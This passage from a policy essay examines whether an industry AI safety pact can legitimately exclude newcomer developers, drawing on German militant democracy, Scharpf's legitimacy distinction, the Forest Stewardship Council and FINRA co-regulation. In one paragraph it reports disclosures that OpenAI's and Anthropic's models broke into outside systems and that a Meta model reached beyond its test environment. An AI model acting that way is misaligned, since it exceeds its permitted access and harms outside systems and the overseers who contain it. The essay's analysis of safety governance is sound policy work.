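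Exclusion from a pact can be harmless, but it can bankrupt a developer if customers and suppliers insist on membership. Developers can sell AI today without joining the accord. If membership becomes a condition of doing business, the members will need a better reason for leaving a developer out than a German party needs for declining a coalition. AfD voters still have representatives when the CDU refuses to govern with their party, but a bankrupt developer's customers have to find another supplier.

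### Militant democracy

The firewall against the AfD draws on *militant democracy*, the idea that a democracy may restrict the freedoms of people who would use them to abolish it. The other parties don't isolate the AfD for being new. Karl Loewenstein, a constitutional lawyer who had left Nazi Germany for the United States, developed the idea in two 1937 articles titled *Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights*. He saw fascism more as a technique for taking power than as a set of beliefs. Fascists used elections, free speech and free assembly to win power, then took these rights away from everybody else. He described how other European states had begun to defend themselves, for example by banning party militias and political uniforms.

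West Germany put this idea into its constitution in 1949. A party is unconstitutional if its aims or its supporters' behaviour show that it seeks to undermine or abolish the free democratic order. At least six of the Constitutional Court's eight judges must agree to a ban. The Court banned a neo-Nazi party in 1952 and the Communist Party in 1956.

In 2017 the Court refused to ban the NPD because, although it found the party's aims hostile to the constitution, it saw no sign that the party could achieve them. Parliament then introduced a milder penalty, the loss of state funding, and in 2024 the Court imposed it for six years on the party, by then renamed Die Heimat.

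Governments could abuse Loewenstein's idea by calling their rivals enemies of democracy. German law reduces that danger by requiring an independent court, a large majority of judges and evidence of a real threat. The parties that maintain the firewall don't have to meet these conditions, but they can't take away the AfD's seats. A pact that could cut a developer off from customers or chips would have more power over that developer than the firewall has over the AfD, so the pact should meet conditions closer to the Court's.

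For a developer, the closest equivalent to a party's hostility to the constitution is conduct that defeats the purpose of a safety pact. The table applies this standard to some likely cases.

| Conduct or characteristic | Ground for exclusion? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses safety tests that members take | yes, if its models are capable enough to be dangerous | nobody else can judge the risk |
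| Hides a serious incident | yes | others can't protect themselves |
| Releases a model that failed an agreed test | yes | the release creates the danger the pact is meant to prevent |
| Publishes a model's weights | only if tests show a serious danger | nobody can recall the weights, but many models are fairly harmless |
| Distils a rival's model through false accounts | not by itself | the rival can block it or sue, and the copy may be safe |
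| Is based in China | not for companies to decide | a government can restrict it openly on grounds of national security |
| Is new, small or cheap | no | none of these makes a model dangerous |

Refusing a test is the strongest of these grounds, but a newcomer may have a good reason to refuse. It may be unable to pay, or it may fear that testers with ties to its competitors will leak its methods. A refusal should count against a developer only after a neutral tester has offered a test at a price the developer can afford.

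Members would have to meet the same standard as newcomers. OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed that their models broke into outside systems, and Mascellino noted that Meta had disclosed an incident in which a model reached beyond its test environment. Most newcomers have reported nothing similar, perhaps because their models are weaker or because they haven't looked. If one incident were enough for exclusion, the accord would lose three of its six signatories, and every developer would have a reason to hide future break-ins. It would be fairer to exclude a developer for concealing an incident or failing to fix its cause.

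### Who should set the pace

Karpf agrees with Amodei that AI development should slow down, and believes that Amodei's concern is genuine. But he objects that an industry can't be trusted to restrain itself when its moral concerns conflict with its interests. He thinks Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which can revise them whenever they get in its way. He compares the proposed evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron. Like SE Gyges, he rejects the comparison with bank supervisors, and he stresses that the government can impose severe fines on banks.

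Karpf would rather have the government regulate the companies as an adversary. He expects they would slow down on their own if they were liable when their products hacked websites and the government strictly enforced that liability. He also cited Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who thinks the commission could already be much more aggressive.

Liability has an advantage for newcomers, because they need nobody's permission to enter the market. It works less well for disasters that cost more than the company is worth. Suppose a release has a 1% chance of causing $300 billion in damage, an expected damage of $3 billion. A startup worth $1 billion can lose no more than that, so its expected loss is only $10 million. A company worth $1 trillion would face the full $3 billion. Liability alone would therefore restrain the leaders more than small developers with equally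 dangerous models. Compulsory insurance could correct that, but it would bring back the high fixed costs that keep newcomers out.

Others besides Karpf have criticised self-appointed regulators. Three days after Amodei's first essay, Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian developer Cohere, said that a "small group of companies in Silicon Valley" shouldn't be in charge of AI safety, according to The Canadian Press' *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (2026). Two weeks later, six larger companies signed the accord without Cohere. The subscribers suing over the alleged slowdown pact also want binding safety rules to come from publicly accountable governments, according to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Collusion?* (2026).

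Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, objected to more than the pact, arguing that a legitimate democratic process would begin by deciding whether to build machines meant to replace human labour, and that "No one voted for this". Companies ask the public how to adjust the technology but never whether it should exist. This is a serious objection to AI development, but not a strong one to pacing. The companies made that decision without the voters long before anyone proposed a pact, and slower development would give voters more time to overrule them. Amodei made a similar point in September, writing that society must have a say and that pacing would allow more time for public deliberation.

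The main reply to Karpf is that somebody has to act while legislatures don't. In June Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, a talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. Thierer (2022) used the term "pacing problem" for the growing gap between new technology and governments' ability to keep up with it, and argued that regulators can't oversee every innovation, however much politicians want them to. The slowness of government can therefore be used to argue for temporary self-restraint by companies or against regulation more generally.

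Companies can move faster than Congress. Altman took only hours to match Amodei's promise to admit evaluators. In November Anthropic delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, by at least six weeks. No American law required that delay or the 14-day wait.

The same announcement also supports Karpf. Amodei wants the law to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days, as Parekh noted, so Anthropic is doing between a sixth and a quarter of what he considers right for the industry. A company that waited 90 days alone might fall behind its rivals, which could explain the gap without bad faith. But the gap still suggests that voluntary action will fall well short of what even its advocates think necessary, unless somebody binds the other companies.

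Governments are also slow partly by choice. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes domestic regulation to control when developers in a country build AI above a specified level of capability. According to the AI Futures Project, the US government could already require this with little preparation. In 2026 the obstacle was mainly political. Trump opposed legislation, and Amodei's proposals had met with "a chilly reception outside Anthropic", according to Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026).

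An essay in City Journal recommended self-regulation, citing an Ipsos poll in which most Democrats and most Republicans didn't know which party had the better plan for AI. But voters who don't know which party's plan is better have not authorised companies to decide.

Amodei himself doesn't want companies to decide forever. In a television interview that Lovely quoted, he suggested that democratic governments might one day share oversight of the technology, but said this would be "the work of years". He has also written that AI as capable as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2027. If he is right about both timelines, a few companies will make the most important decisions before any such oversight exists.

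*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), written with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, proposes a citizens' assembly independent of both the developers and national governments. It compares the AI race to a stag hunt, a game in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay together, but any one of them can catch a hare alone. Every hunter prefers the stag and settles for a hare only for fear that another will leave. The hunters need proof from a witness they all trust that the others are staying, but they don't need a ruler to force them. Landemore argues that evaluators can't be that witness if the companies hire them and define the risk levels they judge by.

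Members of a citizens' assembly, usually chosen by lottery, would have no product to sell, but they would need time and a government willing to act on their recommendations. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens spent five weekends on abortion law in 2016 and 2017 and could only advise. An assembly on AI could plausibly decide how much risk the public should accept, but it could hardly rule on each new model.

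### Does a good result make a private rule legitimate?

A distinction from the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf's *Governing in Europe* (1999) is useful for describing this dispute. Decisions have *input legitimacy* when they reflect what the people want, and *output legitimacy* when they solve the people's common problems. Scharpf used the distinction to judge the European Union, whose decisions voters influence only indirectly. Karpf's objection is mainly about input legitimacy, while Amodei's reply is mainly about output legitimacy.

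Scharpf thought output legitimacy depended on both good results and institutions that stop powerful people from serving themselves, such as elections, independent experts or negotiations among the groups affected. The developers would have to show that their pact reduced the danger and that they hadn't used it to enrich themselves at others' expense. Both are hard to show. If no disaster happens, nobody can be sure that the pact prevented one. The chemical industry also kept Responsible Care going for years despite its poor results.

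In *Legitimacy and the Privatization of Environmental Governance* (2002), Benjamin Cashore studied how private rules gain authority without elections or state power, mainly in forestry. Environmental groups and businesses founded the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) in 1993, a year after governments had failed to agree on a binding treaty on forests. Forest owners who follow the council's standards can sell wood under its label, and retailers press their suppliers to obtain the label. The council divides votes equally among economic, social and environmental interests, so timber companies can't write the standards alone. The American forest industry responded with its own programme.

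Cashore distinguished people who accept a private rule because it benefits them from those who think it is right and those who take it for granted. Support that depends on benefits is the least durable, since it can disappear when the benefits do. The accord's members may think it is right as well as useful, but newcomers have little reason to think so while six other companies write the standards without them.

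The history of the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) also supports Amodei's side, because its founders didn't wait for governments that had just failed to act. But a sawmill without the FSC label can still sell wood, so the FSC is a weaker precedent the more a pact's members can prevent outsiders from selling.

### Terms for a pact open to newcomers

A pact could answer many of these objections if its members accepted five conditions.

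A safety pact should publish its admission criteria and accept every developer that meets them. The criteria should concern conduct, such as taking the tests and reporting incidents, and someone other than the members should apply them. The Frontier Model Forum's rule that a member must already deploy frontier models would not qualify. The best argument against open admission is that every new member with a veto can make rules harder to change, but membership needn't include a veto. An independent board could decide by majority after hearing all the members, though the leading developers would have to give up some control in return for a larger pact.

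Small developers should get help with the cost of compliance. According to Lawfare, startups dispute that exempting companies with less than $500 million in revenue spares them the burden. If testing cost each developer $20 million a year, the leaders could pay for ten newcomers with $200 million, about what Anthropic alone plans to spend on evaluation each year. This help could make the race more dangerous, since more competitors mean more risk in some models of AI races. The leaders should therefore pay for tests but not for training, and an independent body should distribute the money so that no newcomer has to show its model to a competitor.

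The pact should also have an expiry date, so that its members must justify it again. They might race as the date approaches, but not necessarily if they expect to renew. Take the payoffs from the repeated game (5 for cheating, 3 for mutual restraint and 1 for racing), a discount factor of 0.9 per quarter and terms of two years. Suppose that no outsider catches up, and that a breach ends the pact for good. A member then does better to keep its promise even in the last quarter if it thinks renewal is at least 18% likely. With a discount factor of 0.6, that threshold rises to 67%. Patient companies can therefore keep to a pact that expires, although the least willing member could use each renewal to demand weaker rules. To limit that risk, the duties to test and report could continue while only the restrictions on pace expire.

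Outside enforcement is the most important condition for safety and also the most dangerous for newcomers. Weiser proposed "co-regulation" for disputes between internet companies, in which a public agency supervises a self-regulatory body. American stockbrokers are already regulated in a similar way. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body, can fine or expel them, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, approves its rules. FINRA's membership fell from about 5,000 firms in 2007 to about 3,300 in 2023. The financial crisis and mergers probably explain some of that decline, and the cost of compliance may explain some too. An AI pact without enforcement would probably repeat the failure of Responsible Care, so the risk to newcomers is worth taking if they can join on fair terms and challenge decisions against them.

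That requires a right of appeal to people whom the members don't employ or choose. A firm that FINRA refuses to admit can appeal within the organisation, then to the SEC, then to a federal court. AI developers would need a faster procedure. The newcomer with $120 million in cash, losing $10 million a month after its revenue halved, would spend half its money during a six-month appeal. If the pact rejected it over paperwork or an unpaid fee, it should be able to keep selling until the appeal ends. If its model failed a test for dangerous abilities, it should wait, because a later ruling can restore its access to customers but can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.
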